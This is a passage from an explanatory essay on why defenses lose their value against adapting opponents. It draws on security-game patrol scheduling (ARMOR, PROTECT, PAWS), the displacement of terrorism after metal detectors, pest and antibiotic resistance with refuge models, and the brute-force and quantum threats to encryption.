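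Even when the guard's schedule is the same, the average loss can depend on whether robbers see it. In the earlier example where robbers value both targets at 8, the guard splits the time equally in either case. If robbers can't see the schedule, they hit the bank 37.5% of the time in equilibrium, and the average loss rises from 3 to 3.75. The owners benefit from a visible schedule here because it leads robbers to choose the shop.

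*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that randomizing helps only if the attacker responds to the probabilities and not to the defender's actual choice that day. A robber who can look through the bank's window will always go where the guard isn't. If the guard is at the bank 62.5% of the time, the average loss is then 7.5 (0.625 × 6 plus 0.375 × 10), which is worse than the loss of 6 from keeping the guard at the bank permanently.

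### Attackers who make mistakes

People don't always pick the best target. Quantal response models replace the perfect best response with a probability of attacking each target:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_a(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_a(j)}}.$$

Better targets attract more attacks, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. The attacker chooses completely at random when $\lambda$ is 0 and approaches a perfect best response as $\lambda$ grows.

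In the original bank-and-shop example, a robber with $\lambda = 0.1$ is careless. Even if the guard is always at the bank, this robber tries the bank 35% of the time, so the expected loss is 3.87 instead of the 6 lost to a careful robber. The best schedule against careless robbers puts the guard at the bank about 78% of the time and reduces the loss to 3.59. This is slightly better than the equalizing schedule, which gives a loss of 3.75 whatever $\lambda$ is. But if the robbers turn out to be careful, the loss under the 78% schedule is 4.68, so in this example the planner risks more than it gains by exploiting attackers' mistakes.

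PROTECT, the Coast Guard's patrol scheduler, uses this model for terrorists. The main difficulty is choosing $\lambda$, since nobody has a data set of terrorist attacks on the Port of Boston. With Boston's payoffs, An and his co-authors found that an attacker with $\lambda = 0.5$ chose almost at random and one with $\lambda = 4$ almost perfectly. They settled on 1.5 because it gave the best average result when the real value could be anywhere between those two values, and they list how to choose $\lambda$ as a problem for future work.

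### Evidence from simulation

Pita and colleagues describe ARMOR, a system that began scheduling road checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007 and dog patrols in the terminals that November. They compared its schedules with ones that gave every site the same probability of being covered. Three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule did better than six on the uniform one, with an expected reward for the police of 1.37 compared with −1.47 on a typical Friday.

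With equal numbers of teams, ARMOR's schedule had to score at least as well as the other schedule, because it maximizes the expected reward against a particular model of attackers, and the researchers scored both schedules with that reward and that model. The result still measures how much the weighting matters if the model is right. The 50% row in the table above shows the same effect on a small scale.

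A stronger test is to change the assumptions. In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) quadrupled the police's loss from a successful attack. ARMOR's schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. The payoffs also hardly changed when attackers broke ties at random or in the way worst for the police. But the researchers warn that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

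For PROTECT, An and colleagues simulated attackers with many values of $\lambda$. Across the range of values they considered realistic, their schedule did better than one designed for a perfect attacker. The advantage grew when boat crews failed to follow the schedule exactly. A schedule designed for a perfect attacker tends to leave several targets tied for the largest expected loss, so any error leaves one of them less protected. The equalizing schedule for the bank and the shop has this weakness. If robbers notice that the guard is actually at the bank 52.5% of the time, the loss rises from 3.75 to 4.75, and if they notice that the figure is 72.5%, it rises to 4.35.

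### Evidence from people playing attackers

Taylor and colleagues also report laboratory experiments in which volunteers played a game about pirates and treasure, modeled on an attack on an airport terminal. The researchers paid the volunteers according to how well they did, and varied how much of the defense the volunteers could see, from none to all of it. ARMOR's schedules did better than uniform randomization in every condition, often by a large margin. These experiments are better evidence than the simulations, because the attackers could depart from the model. But the volunteers were not terrorists, and the researchers gave them the payoffs and a fixed list of targets.

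A team of Coast Guard staff assessed the Port of Boston as members of al-Qaeda or its affiliates might see it, and judged that the patrols deterred attackers more after PROTECT than before. An and his co-authors call this a positive trend but give no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement was.

### Evidence from the field

Real outcomes are harder to interpret. In January 2009, police at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR found firearms in seven separate stops. Taylor and his co-authors call this encouraging but not conclusive. They don't give a comparable count from before ARMOR, and the checkpoints changed in other ways. Police had previously run one checkpoint a day, all day, in a fixed rotation. Afterwards, a larger budget paid for several at once, and they moved during the day. Also, people with guns in their cars aren't necessarily planning an attack.

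PROTECT started scheduling the Coast Guard's patrols in Boston in April 2011, and patrol records show that it changed when and where crews patrolled. Before then, crews patrolled much less on one day of the week and visited valuable targets irregularly. Afterwards, they no longer had a quiet day and visited those targets consistently. The Coast Guard also had no documented reports of illicit activity in the port before PROTECT, and crews reported more of it afterwards with the same resources. An and colleagues count this in PROTECT's favor. Crews could well have noticed more, but they had also received better guidance on how to patrol, and a rise in illicit activity would also have led to more reports.

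Deterrence is the effect that matters most for both systems, but Taylor and colleagues point out that measuring it would require knowing how many attacks did not happen. Terrorist attacks on any one airport or port are so rare that their absence is weak evidence of deterrence.

Poaching is a better subject for field tests because it is common and leaves traces. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) predicts where rangers are likely to find snares and plans patrols accordingly. In its first test, in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, rangers searched two seldom-patrolled areas for a month and found three sets of snares, which *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes as better than 91% of earlier months. That test had no control group. In a later eight-month test across 27 areas, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometer in the areas PAWS rated high-threat as in those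 it rated low-threat.

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reports more careful tests in Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park and Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary. Rangers searched little-patrolled areas without being told the predicted risk. The table shows how many of the one-kilometer squares they searched had signs of poaching.

| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
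|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The differences are statistically significant in both parks, but uneven search effort weakens the Murchison Falls results. In the first test there, rangers walked about 4 km per high-risk square and 1.3 km per low-risk square, and longer searches find more. Per kilometer walked, they made only about half as many finds in the high-risk squares as in the low-risk ones. This reversal may mean little, because the numbers are small and a square counts once however many snares it contains. In Srepok, rangers made similar efforts in all three groups of squares, and finds still differed clearly between the groups, as predicted.

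Rangers in Srepok also removed over a thousand snares in the first month, compared with 200 or 300 in an average month. Each snare could have killed an animal, so this is the most direct evidence of benefit from any of the three systems. Some of the increase may have other causes, since the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. Xu and her co-authors caution against comparing a test month with historical averages.

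These tests show that PAWS can find where poachers have been setting snares, but not what poachers do once the new patrols become familiar. Fei Fang, who works on PAWS, told ScienceBlog that poachers who notice more frequent patrols in some areas put their snares elsewhere. The planning model in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* leaves out this shift. It places a separate poacher in each square, who decides whether to set snares there based only on the patrols in that square, so a patrol can deter a poacher but can't cause one to move to another square. The model also rewards rangers for snares found, so a patrol that scared off every poacher would score zero.

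The planning half of PAWS also took longer to reach rangers than the predictions did. According to Mongabay (2020), the risk maps were about to become available to parks in general, but the planning feature was not yet ready for release. The developers had already learned from working with rangers that it was unrealistic to prescribe an exact path, because rangers follow clues such as trampled grass and rarely stay on a single path.

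More recent work has added methods faster than field results. *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a case study of a tiger habitat in northeast China to test algorithms for patrols that include local people. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) uses the tools from *GUARD* (2025) to build a simulated game from the movements of GPS-collared elephants in Cameroon. In physical security, *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) notes that researchers have published little on random strategies in recent years.

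### How often attacks move

In the bank and shop example, every robber moves to the shop if the guard stays at the bank. How many real attackers would move is an empirical question, and the best defense depends on the answer. If only a share $s$ of the robbers move to the shop, while the rest give up or keep trying the guarded bank, full-time guarding loses $6s$ on average. This is less than the 3.75 lost under the equalizing schedule whenever $s$ is below 62.5%. If few robbers would move, a planner who assumes they all would chooses the equalizing schedule and loses much of the guard's value.

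The best-known evidence for displacement concerns aircraft hijackings. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and a 1978 study by the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. Landes had counted only hijackings. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to look at other methods as well. They predicted the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of all types, and added variables that switched on when a policy began:

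$$y_t = a + \sum_k A_k\,y_{t-k} + B z_t + e_t.$$

Here $y_t$ lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter $t$, $z_t$ records which policies were in force, and $e_t$ is the error. The matrices $A_k$ describe how earlier attacks of one type affect later attacks of another, and $B$ measures the jump in attacks of each type when a policy starts.

Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports that they increased kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages. *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a University of Alabama article on Enders's work, describes the shift from hijackings to other complex attacks as one-for-one.

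That would be complete displacement in the number of attacks, though not necessarily in harm. When every robber moves from the bank to the shop, the number of robberies stays the same but the loss falls from 10 to 6. Similarly, a kidnapping may endanger fewer people than the hijacking of a full airliner. Enders and Sandler's method also cannot separate the effect of metal detectors from that of any other lasting change that began at the same time. A review summarized by Public Safety Canada accepts that metal detectors reduce hijackings but describes displacement only as possible. It found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure. *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks*, from START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, also concludes that the detectors reduced hijackings but were not effective against other types of attack.

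Ordinary crime seems to move less. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, the practice of making particular crimes harder or riskier, for instance with better locks or lighting. Displacement appeared in 26% of the evaluations' 574 separate checks for side effects. In another 27%, crime also fell outside the protected area or in types of crime that the measure did not target. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits, and a common explanation is that offenders don't know exactly where the protection ends. In the smaller set of studies that allowed a comparison, less crime moved than was prevented, on average.

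The 26% is a share of checks, not of crimes, so it can't stand in for $s$. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the figures are only a general guide. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) similarly conclude that when policing is aimed at particular places, displacement is "far from inevitable" and diffusion seems more likely. Part of their evidence comes from the areas surrounding each operation, where crime that moved across town or changed into another type would not appear.

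The difference between terrorism and ordinary crime is plausible even with these gaps. A thief who finds a car locked may decide that stealing one isn't worth the trouble today, while an organization that exists to carry out attacks is likely to look for another way. Security games can represent both if the planner includes doing nothing among the attacker's options, as ARMOR's planners did. With two checkpoints, one of the two attacker types in their published comparison chose not to attack, and uniform randomization worked as well as ARMOR against that type.

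## Erosion by selection: antibiotics, insecticides and insect-resistant crops

A defense can lose its value even against opponents that don't choose how to respond to it, unlike robbers who notice the guard at the bank and move to the shop. A few bacteria happen to have genes that let them survive an antibiotic, and a few caterpillars happen to have genes that let them survive an insecticide. These survivors leave more offspring than the rest, so the next generation is harder to kill. Pests and germs therefore fall between earthquakes, which don't respond to defenses at all, and burglars, who respond on purpose.

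### How fast resistance spreads

Suppose a share $p$ of a population is resistant to a treatment. A share $s_R$ of the resistant organisms survives it, and so does a smaller share $s_S$ of the susceptible ones. After the treatment, the two groups stand in the proportion $p\,s_R$ to $(1-p)\,s_S$. If all survivors reproduce equally well and offspring take after their parents, the next generation starts in the same proportion:

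$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{s_R}{s_S}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The quantity $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of resistance, so each generation multiplies the odds by the ratio of the survival rates.

If a treatment kills 90% of susceptible organisms and no resistant ones, resistant organisms survive at 1/0.1, or 10, times the rate of susceptible ones. The odds of resistance therefore rise tenfold each generation. If they start at one in a million, they are even after six generations, and half the population is resistant.

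If 20% of the population is left untreated and the survivors from both parts mix and breed freely, a susceptible organism survives with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The ratio of resistant to susceptible survival falls to about 3.6, and resistance takes about eleven generations to reach half the population.

| Generation | Resistant, all treated | Killed, all treated | Resistant, 20% untreated | Killed, 20% untreated |
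|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 90% | 0.0001% | 72% |
| 4 | 1% | 89% | 0.02% | 72% |
| 6 | 50% | 45% | 0.2% | 72% |
| 8 | 99% | 1% | 2.6% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0% | 25% | 54% |
| 12 | nearly 100% | 0% | 81% | 14% |

A test in the first generation favors treating everything, because that kills 90% of the whole population, compared with 72% when less is treated. From the sixth generation on, treating less kills a larger share of the population than treating everything does.

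Repeating the test gives little warning of resistance. If the whole population is treated, the kill rate is still 89% after four generations but falls to 1% after eight. Looking directly for resistant individuals gives earlier warning but takes large samples. When one organism in a thousand is resistant, a tester has to examine about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and resistance is already only three generations from reaching half the population.

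### High doses and refuges

Bt crops, which farmers have grown since 1996, have been a large-scale test of this problem. Added genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* make these plants produce proteins that kill certain insects. To work, the proteins must bind to particular molecules in the insect's gut, so a mutation that disrupts the binding can make the insect resistant. Tabashnik (2025) notes in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* that models published in 1997 predicted resistance in as few as three years.

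The main countermeasure is a refuge, an area of ordinary plants where susceptible insects survive. In the example above, leaving a fifth of the population untreated delayed resistance by only about five generations. A refuge can delay resistance far longer if resistance is recessive, meaning an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene, one from each parent, to survive on the crop.

Let $q$ be the share of all copies of the gene that are the resistant version, and let $u$ be the share of insects that grow up in the refuge. Suppose the crop kills every insect with fewer than two resistant copies. With random mating, a resistant copy has a chance $q$ of sitting in an insect with a second one, which survives anywhere. Otherwise its carrier survives only in the refuge, with probability $u$. A susceptible copy always needs the refuge. Each generation therefore multiplies the odds of the resistant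 copy by

$$\frac{q + (1-q)u}{u} = 1 + q\,\frac{1-u}{u}.$$

With a 20% refuge, this factor is $1 + 4q$. If one copy in a thousand is resistant, the odds rise by only 0.4% per generation, and the resistant version takes more than 250 generations to make up half of all copies. For a pest with five generations a year, that is about fifty years. If a single copy were enough for survival, the odds would at first rise almost fivefold per generation, and nearly three quarters of the insects would be resistant after five generations, or one year.

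Resistance spreads so slowly in the recessive case because a rare resistant copy of the gene is nearly always paired with a susceptible one. The few insects that survive on the crop mate with the many from the refuge, and their offspring, with only one resistant copy each, die on the crop. The strategy needs both the refuge and the high dose. Without a refuge, the only survivors are insects with two resistant copies, which can mate only with one another, so all their offspring are resistant. A lower dose lets insects with one resistant copy survive, so resistance is no longer recessive in practice.

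Sprayed insecticides have trouble meeting the second condition because they break down, so a dose that starts high may later fail to kill insects with one copy of a resistance gene. Houseflies resistant to DDT appeared within a few years of its wide use in the 1940s. A plant that makes its own toxin can keep the dose high, though not every Bt crop does so for every pest it targets. Tabashnik concludes that refuges can delay resistance even when the dose is not high.

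### The global record

Bruce Tabashnik, Yves Carrière and their colleagues have compiled monitoring data from around the world. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) covers 73 cases from the first 25 years of Bt crops. Each case is the response of one pest species to one Bt protein in one country.

| Status | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained susceptibility | No significant decrease in susceptibility | 30 |
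| Early warning | A genetic decrease, but no evidence that the crop works less well in the field | 17 |
| Practical resistance | More than half the insects in a population are resistant, and the crop works less well | 26 |

Cases of practical resistance rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 in 2020. Of the 80 cases in Tabashnik's August 2024 update, 30 are practical resistance. *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt* (Wang, Kerns and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 35, involving 11 species in eight countries. These figures do not measure how much farmland has lost its protection, since a country counts as a case even if only some of its pest populations are resistant.

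The 30 successes may not last. Bt corn controlled the European corn borer in North America for over 25 years, but *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer* reports resistance to one toxin in Nova Scotia in 2018 and to two more in Canadian test plots between 2019 and 2023. Still, many pests have taken much longer to evolve resistance than the three years that modelers warned was possible. Resistance has evolved more slowly where it is inherited recessively and refuges are abundant, as the theory predicts.

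### Pink bollworm in the United States and India

The clearest comparison involves a single pest, the pink bollworm, a moth whose larvae feed inside cotton bolls, where sprays hardly reach them. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how differently the same defense turned out in the three countries that grow the most cotton.

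In Arizona, most growers planted the required refuges, non-Bt cotton made up more than 25% of the total every year from 1996 to 2005, and the pest stayed susceptible. From 2006, regulators let growers drop the refuges because an eradication program was replacing them with sterile moths. A wild moth that mates with a sterile one leaves no offspring, so resistant survivors can't pass on their genes. Such a program would have been hopeless against a large population, but Bt cotton kept the wild one small. The program had released 11.4 billion sterile moths in Arizona by 2014. Between 2010 and 2018, inspectors found no larvae in 86,413 non-Bt bolls, and in 2018 the Department of Agriculture declared the pest eradicated from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States.

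India legalized Bt cotton in 2002. The government required refuges of at least 20%, but farmers largely failed to plant them. Researchers first found pink bollworm resistant to the original toxin, Cry1Ac, in a population sampled in Gujarat in 2008. *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China* reports that no major change in management followed, and that the pest was unusually abundant on Bt cotton in four Gujarat districts the next year. By 2015, pink bollworm had also developed widespread practical resistance to a two-toxin cotton introduced in 2006.

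The formula for recessive resistance gives a rough estimate of how much refuges matter. While resistant copies are rare, their odds grow at a rate proportional to $(1-u)/u$, where $u$ is the refuge's share of the crop. This ratio is 3 with a 25% refuge and about 16 with a 6% refuge, which was the share of India's cotton without Bt in 2019. Resistance would therefore spread about five times as fast with the smaller refuge.

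One rival explanation is that the Indian pest had more genetic variation, since the species probably originated in or near India. Fabrick and colleagues find that resistance involves the same two genes in Indian fields as in laboratory strains from the United States and China, and conclude that management explains the different outcomes. This evidence weakens the genetic explanation, but the countries also differ in other ways, and India released no sterile moths.

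China never required refuges, and in the Yangtze River Valley only 13% of cotton was non-Bt between 2007 and 2009. Tests from 2008 to 2010 showed a small increase in resistance. Farmers then began planting far more second-generation seed from crosses between Bt and non-Bt cotton, because it was cheaper and yielded more. About a quarter of the plants from such seed lack the toxin, so the farmers were planting refuges without meaning to. Susceptibility recovered between 2011 and 2015, and the recovery lasted at least until 2017.

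Farmers who don't get such a bargain have a weak incentive to plant refuges, because the owner of a refuge loses part of a crop while the susceptible moths it produces help everyone nearby. David Hennessy, an economist quoted in Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025), says that each farmer ignores the harm that resistance does to others. He adds that many farmers use more rootworm-resistant corn than is good for their own profits, so better information might help a little even without stricter rules.

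### Combining toxins

A crop that produces two toxins, which entomologists call a pyramid, should stay effective longer than single-toxin crops used one after another. If one insect in a million can survive each toxin and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in a trillion can survive both. The calculation fails if the pest is already resistant to one of the toxins, because the pyramid then protects much like a single-toxin crop.

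Tabashnik contrasts two countries where related moths attack cotton. Australian growers used single-toxin cotton with 70% refuges until 2003, then switched completely to two-toxin cotton while the pests were still susceptible to both toxins, and the pests remained so. In the United States, the minimum refuge was 4% and resistance to the first toxin had appeared by 2002. Growers planted single-toxin and two-toxin cotton side by side from 2003 to 2010, which let the pest adapt to one toxin at a time, and it is now resistant to both. The moths are different species, so the growers' choices may not explain the whole difference.

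A third protein, Vip3Aa, now backs up the older ones. It binds to different molecules in the gut, so resistance to the older toxins shouldn't carry over to it. To test whether resistance to Vip3Aa carries over to the older toxins, Wang and colleagues bred five strains of the American moth, *Helicoverpa zea*, to resist Vip3Aa and measured the dose of older toxins needed to kill half the larvae. They found no consistent effect. In 23 comparisons with a susceptible strain, the dose was significantly higher in seven, significantly lower in seven and not clearly different in nine.

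They also tested a strain that resisted all three of the toxins used in one type of cotton. At the higher of two doses, 9 of 64 larvae survived the three together, compared with about 40 expected if the toxins had acted independently. A combination can therefore remain partly effective after each of its toxins has largely failed on its own. These larvae were fed an artificial diet in a laboratory, however, and the evidence from the field is more worrying. Brazil has reported practical resistance to Vip3Aa, and the United States has early signs of it. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* links resistance in rootworms to greater damage in corn that combines Bt proteins with another kind of pest control.

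### Antibiotics

Bacteria usually carry one copy of each gene, so a single resistant copy is enough to make a mutant resistant. The mutant also reproduces without a partner, so no susceptible mate dilutes the resistance in its offspring. The simple rule therefore applies, and bacteria can go through many generations in a day.

Selection can quickly make a new drug less effective, as it did with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections. Penicillin came into use in the early 1940s, and by 1942 doctors were finding resistant *S. aureus* in hospital patients. These strains made an enzyme that broke the drug down. Chemists responded with methicillin, which withstands the enzyme, and doctors began using it in 1959. In 1961, Patricia Jevons reported strains in Britain that resisted methicillin too. They used a different defense, making an altered version of the protein that the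 drug attacks.

Geneticists later compared the genomes of stored samples and concluded that the gene for methicillin resistance had entered *S. aureus* by the mid-1940s, long before the drug existed. Penicillin use had probably selected for it. A trial in 1959 could therefore have found methicillin highly effective even though resistant strains were already circulating.

Michael Baym and colleagues made the process visible in 2016 with the MEGA-plate, a dish 120 cm long and 60 cm wide. *In Vitro Resistance-Predicting Studies and In Vitro Resistance-Related Parameters* describes its design. The dish holds bands of solid black agar, a jelly that feeds bacteria, with more antibiotic in each successive band. A layer of soft agar on top lets the bacteria swim. The bacteria start in a band with no antibiotic. Once they have used up the food there, only a mutant that can tolerate the antibiotic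 in the next band can move on. Its descendants fill that band until one of them can enter the next.

Baym's group exposed *E. coli* to the antibiotic trimethoprim, and in less than two weeks mutants were growing at about a thousand times the dose that had stopped their ancestors. A later experiment with ampicillin, described in *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, began at twice the dose that stopped the original strain. Bacteria reached the strongest band, at 600 µg/ml, within nine days. Some samples tolerated more than 1,000 µg/ml, which is over 400 times the original limit and similar to what resistant strains from patients tolerate.

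The bands matter because each asks for only a modest improvement. A single mutant that can jump from no drug to the highest dose would be far rarer, so a test of the original strain at that dose would probably have shown complete protection. Numbers matter as well, since a larger population is more likely to contain a suitable mutant. (Vaccines usually outlast drugs partly because they act before an infection has grown so large.)

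*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* estimates the harm that resistance does to patients in 204 countries and territories, using statistical models where data are missing. *Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatric Infections* reports its estimates for 2021 as 1.14 million deaths attributable to resistance and 4.71 million associated with it. The first figure counts deaths that would not have happened if the same infections had been susceptible to the drugs, while the second also includes people with resistant infections who might have died anyway. The first is therefore the better measure of how many deaths result from antibiotics losing their effectiveness.

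If present trends continue, deaths attributable to antibiotic resistance could reach 1.91 million a year by 2050. But deaths from resistant infections among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, mainly because of vaccination, infection prevention and better access to care. Preventing infections reduces deaths even when the drugs don't regain their effectiveness.

### Why resistance outlasts the treatment

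Resistant organisms often do worse than susceptible ones when the treatment is absent, which biologists call a fitness cost. For example, an altered gut molecule that keeps a toxin from binding may also do its normal job less well. Resistance can also be incomplete, meaning that resistant insects do worse on Bt plants than on ordinary ones. Carrière and Tabashnik (2023), in *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*, find that both traits are associated with slower evolution of resistance to Bt crops.

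These costs can turn selection around even while the treatment continues. Suppose resistant organisms leave a fraction $k$ fewer offspring in the untreated part of the population. With simple inheritance, resistance declines if

$$u\,k > (1-u)(s_R - s_S).$$

The left side is what resistant organisms lose in the refuge, and the right side is what they gain under treatment, where $s_R$ now includes any fitness cost of resistance there. Raising the refuge from 13% to 25% more than doubles the weight of the loss relative to the gain. Fabrick and colleagues report that models with fitness costs and incomplete resistance can account for the recovery in the Yangtze River Valley once farmers planted the mixed seed.

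Stopping treatment removes the benefit of resistance, but resistance may take a long time to disappear. If resistant individuals leave 10% fewer offspring than susceptible ones, the ratio of resistant to susceptible individuals falls by 10% each generation, and resistance takes about 44 generations to fall from half the population to 1%. In the first example, treatment raised it from 1% to half in two generations. If resistant individuals leave only 1% fewer offspring, the fall takes more than 450 generations, and if they leave just as many, it never happens.

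The harm that resistance does to its carriers also tends to shrink, because mutations that repair the damage without removing the resistance spread through the resistant population. In bacteria, genes for resistance to several antibiotics are often on the same plasmid, a small ring of DNA. If doctors stop using one of these drugs but keep using another, they may still preserve resistance to the first.

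Even after a successful rest, a treatment loses its effectiveness faster than it did the first time. When resistance has fallen back to 1%, the treatment in the first example kills 89% of the population, almost as much as when it was new. But resistance is 10,000 times as common as it was at the start, so if treatment resumes, resistance will reach half the population in two generations instead of six.

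### How far the comparison with human attackers goes

A defense that selection will erode can look the same in a one-time test as one that an opponent's strategy will erode. Both processes shift the mix of attacks toward those the defense handles badly, and they can do so after a test that measured everything correctly. Spreading protection among independent defenses helps in both cases, as long as the opponent can't adapt to them one at a time.

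But selection can only multiply variants that already exist, and each step toward resistance has to help, or at least do little harm, when it appears. Baym's group found that the most resistant mutants did not always lead the advance across the plate, because less resistant ones in front of them had already taken the space and food. A human attacker can spend months on steps that bring no benefit until the last one works. The people who broke the machine-learning defenses worked this way, rebuilding each defense and writing an attack for it, and nobody could have predicted their success from how common such attacks were beforehand.

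The selection rule is useful because it forecasts the spread of resistance from a starting frequency and two survival rates. Biologists can also freeze bacteria and later test them against earlier or later treatments. Human attackers have no comparable starting frequency. A workaround that nobody knows today could have thousands of users next week if one person publishes it. Bacteria can copy resistance in a limited way, by passing plasmids to one another, sometimes between species, but insects mostly have to inherit it. People can also prepare for a defense that isn't in use yet, which neither bacteria nor insects can do.

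Refuges would work especially badly against human attackers. They work on insects because resistant survivors mate with susceptible insects from the refuge and have susceptible offspring. Leaving the old lock on a fifth of all houses might reduce burglars' incentive to learn to open a new one, but burglars who had already learned would keep the skill.

Unlike insects, human attackers can be deterred, which favors the defender. A fraudster who expects to lose 5 per attempt can quit, so a filter may prevent fraud that it would have failed to block. Bt cotton can kill caterpillars or shrink the next generation, but it can't deter them, because they hatch on the plant whatever their chances of survival.

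## Defenses that adaptation does not undo

Some defenses keep their value however hard opponents work against them. After decades of vaccination, the measles virus has not evolved a way around the vaccine, and trying every key is still infeasible against a modern cipher. But some of these cases also show how a long-lasting advantage can end.

### Encryption and the price of one more bit

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, which is a string of ones and zeros. An attacker who finds no flaw in the cipher can still try every key. There are $2^k$ keys of $k$ bits, so an attacker who tests $r$ keys per second needs on average

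$$T = \frac{2^{k-1}}{r}$$

seconds. One more bit doubles $T$ but costs the defender almost nothing. With the fraud filter in the first section, by contrast, the attacker could undo most of the defense by spending 10 more per attempt.

The attacker also can't tell when a key is nearly right. A key with 55 of its 56 bits correct produces gibberish, just as a random key does. If the attacker could check each bit separately, 56 tests would be enough.

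The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, shows one way that such an advantage can end. Its keys had 56 bits, which critics immediately said was too short. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, announced that it had built a machine for under $250,000 that tested 88 billion keys per second and found a DES key in 56 hours. The search was lucky, since at that rate the machine had tested only about a quarter of the 72 quadrillion possible keys. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, put the average search time at 4.5 days.

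EFF's machine exploited only one weakness in DES, the length of the key. Computers had become cheaper while the key stayed the same length. According to Dr. Dobb's, forecasts of the machine's cost going back to the late 1970s were "dead-on", yet less than six weeks before the announcement a senior Justice Department official had denied that the FBI could crack DES.

A longer key solves this problem. The 1998 machine would need about 60 billion billion years, on average, to find a 128-bit key. If attackers' computers double in speed every two years, each extra bit offsets two years of improvement, so 72 extra bits offset 144 years.

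### Quantum computers and public-key systems

An attacker can also win by finding a faster method than trying every key. This is the threat to public-key systems, which let strangers agree on a secret key or check a digital signature. Their security depends on hard mathematical problems. One system, RSA, relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a given number. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could solve this problem efficiently. In standard versions of his algorithm, the number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the key's length, so doubling the key's length gives the attacker only about eight times as much work.

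Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break a 2048-bit RSA key, but estimates of the necessary size have fallen quickly. In 2019 the best estimate was 20 million qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) running for eight hours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) reduces this to under a million qubits running for less than a week, with the same assumptions about the hardware. The estimate fell because the algorithms and error correction had improved.

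Elliptic-curve systems, which protect most cryptocurrencies, use shorter keys, so quantum computers may break them sooner. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimate that fewer than half a million qubits could break a 256-bit key in minutes, nearly a 20-fold reduction from earlier estimates. They withheld the details and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning the method. Withholding the details may have given defenders only a few extra months. The estimate came out in March 2026, and *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that an independent, open design needing comparable resources for the main arithmetic step followed in June.

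Ciphers in which both sides share a secret key are much safer against quantum attacks. The best known quantum search roughly halves the effective length of the key, so doubling the length restores the old protection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expects its approved ciphers with at least 128 bits of security to remain usable.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing the public-key methods that are vulnerable to quantum computers. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST will discourage these methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Past transitions took 10 to 20 years. A late start is especially harmful for secrets, because attackers can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have a capable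 quantum computer, and defenders can't strengthen the encryption on those copies.

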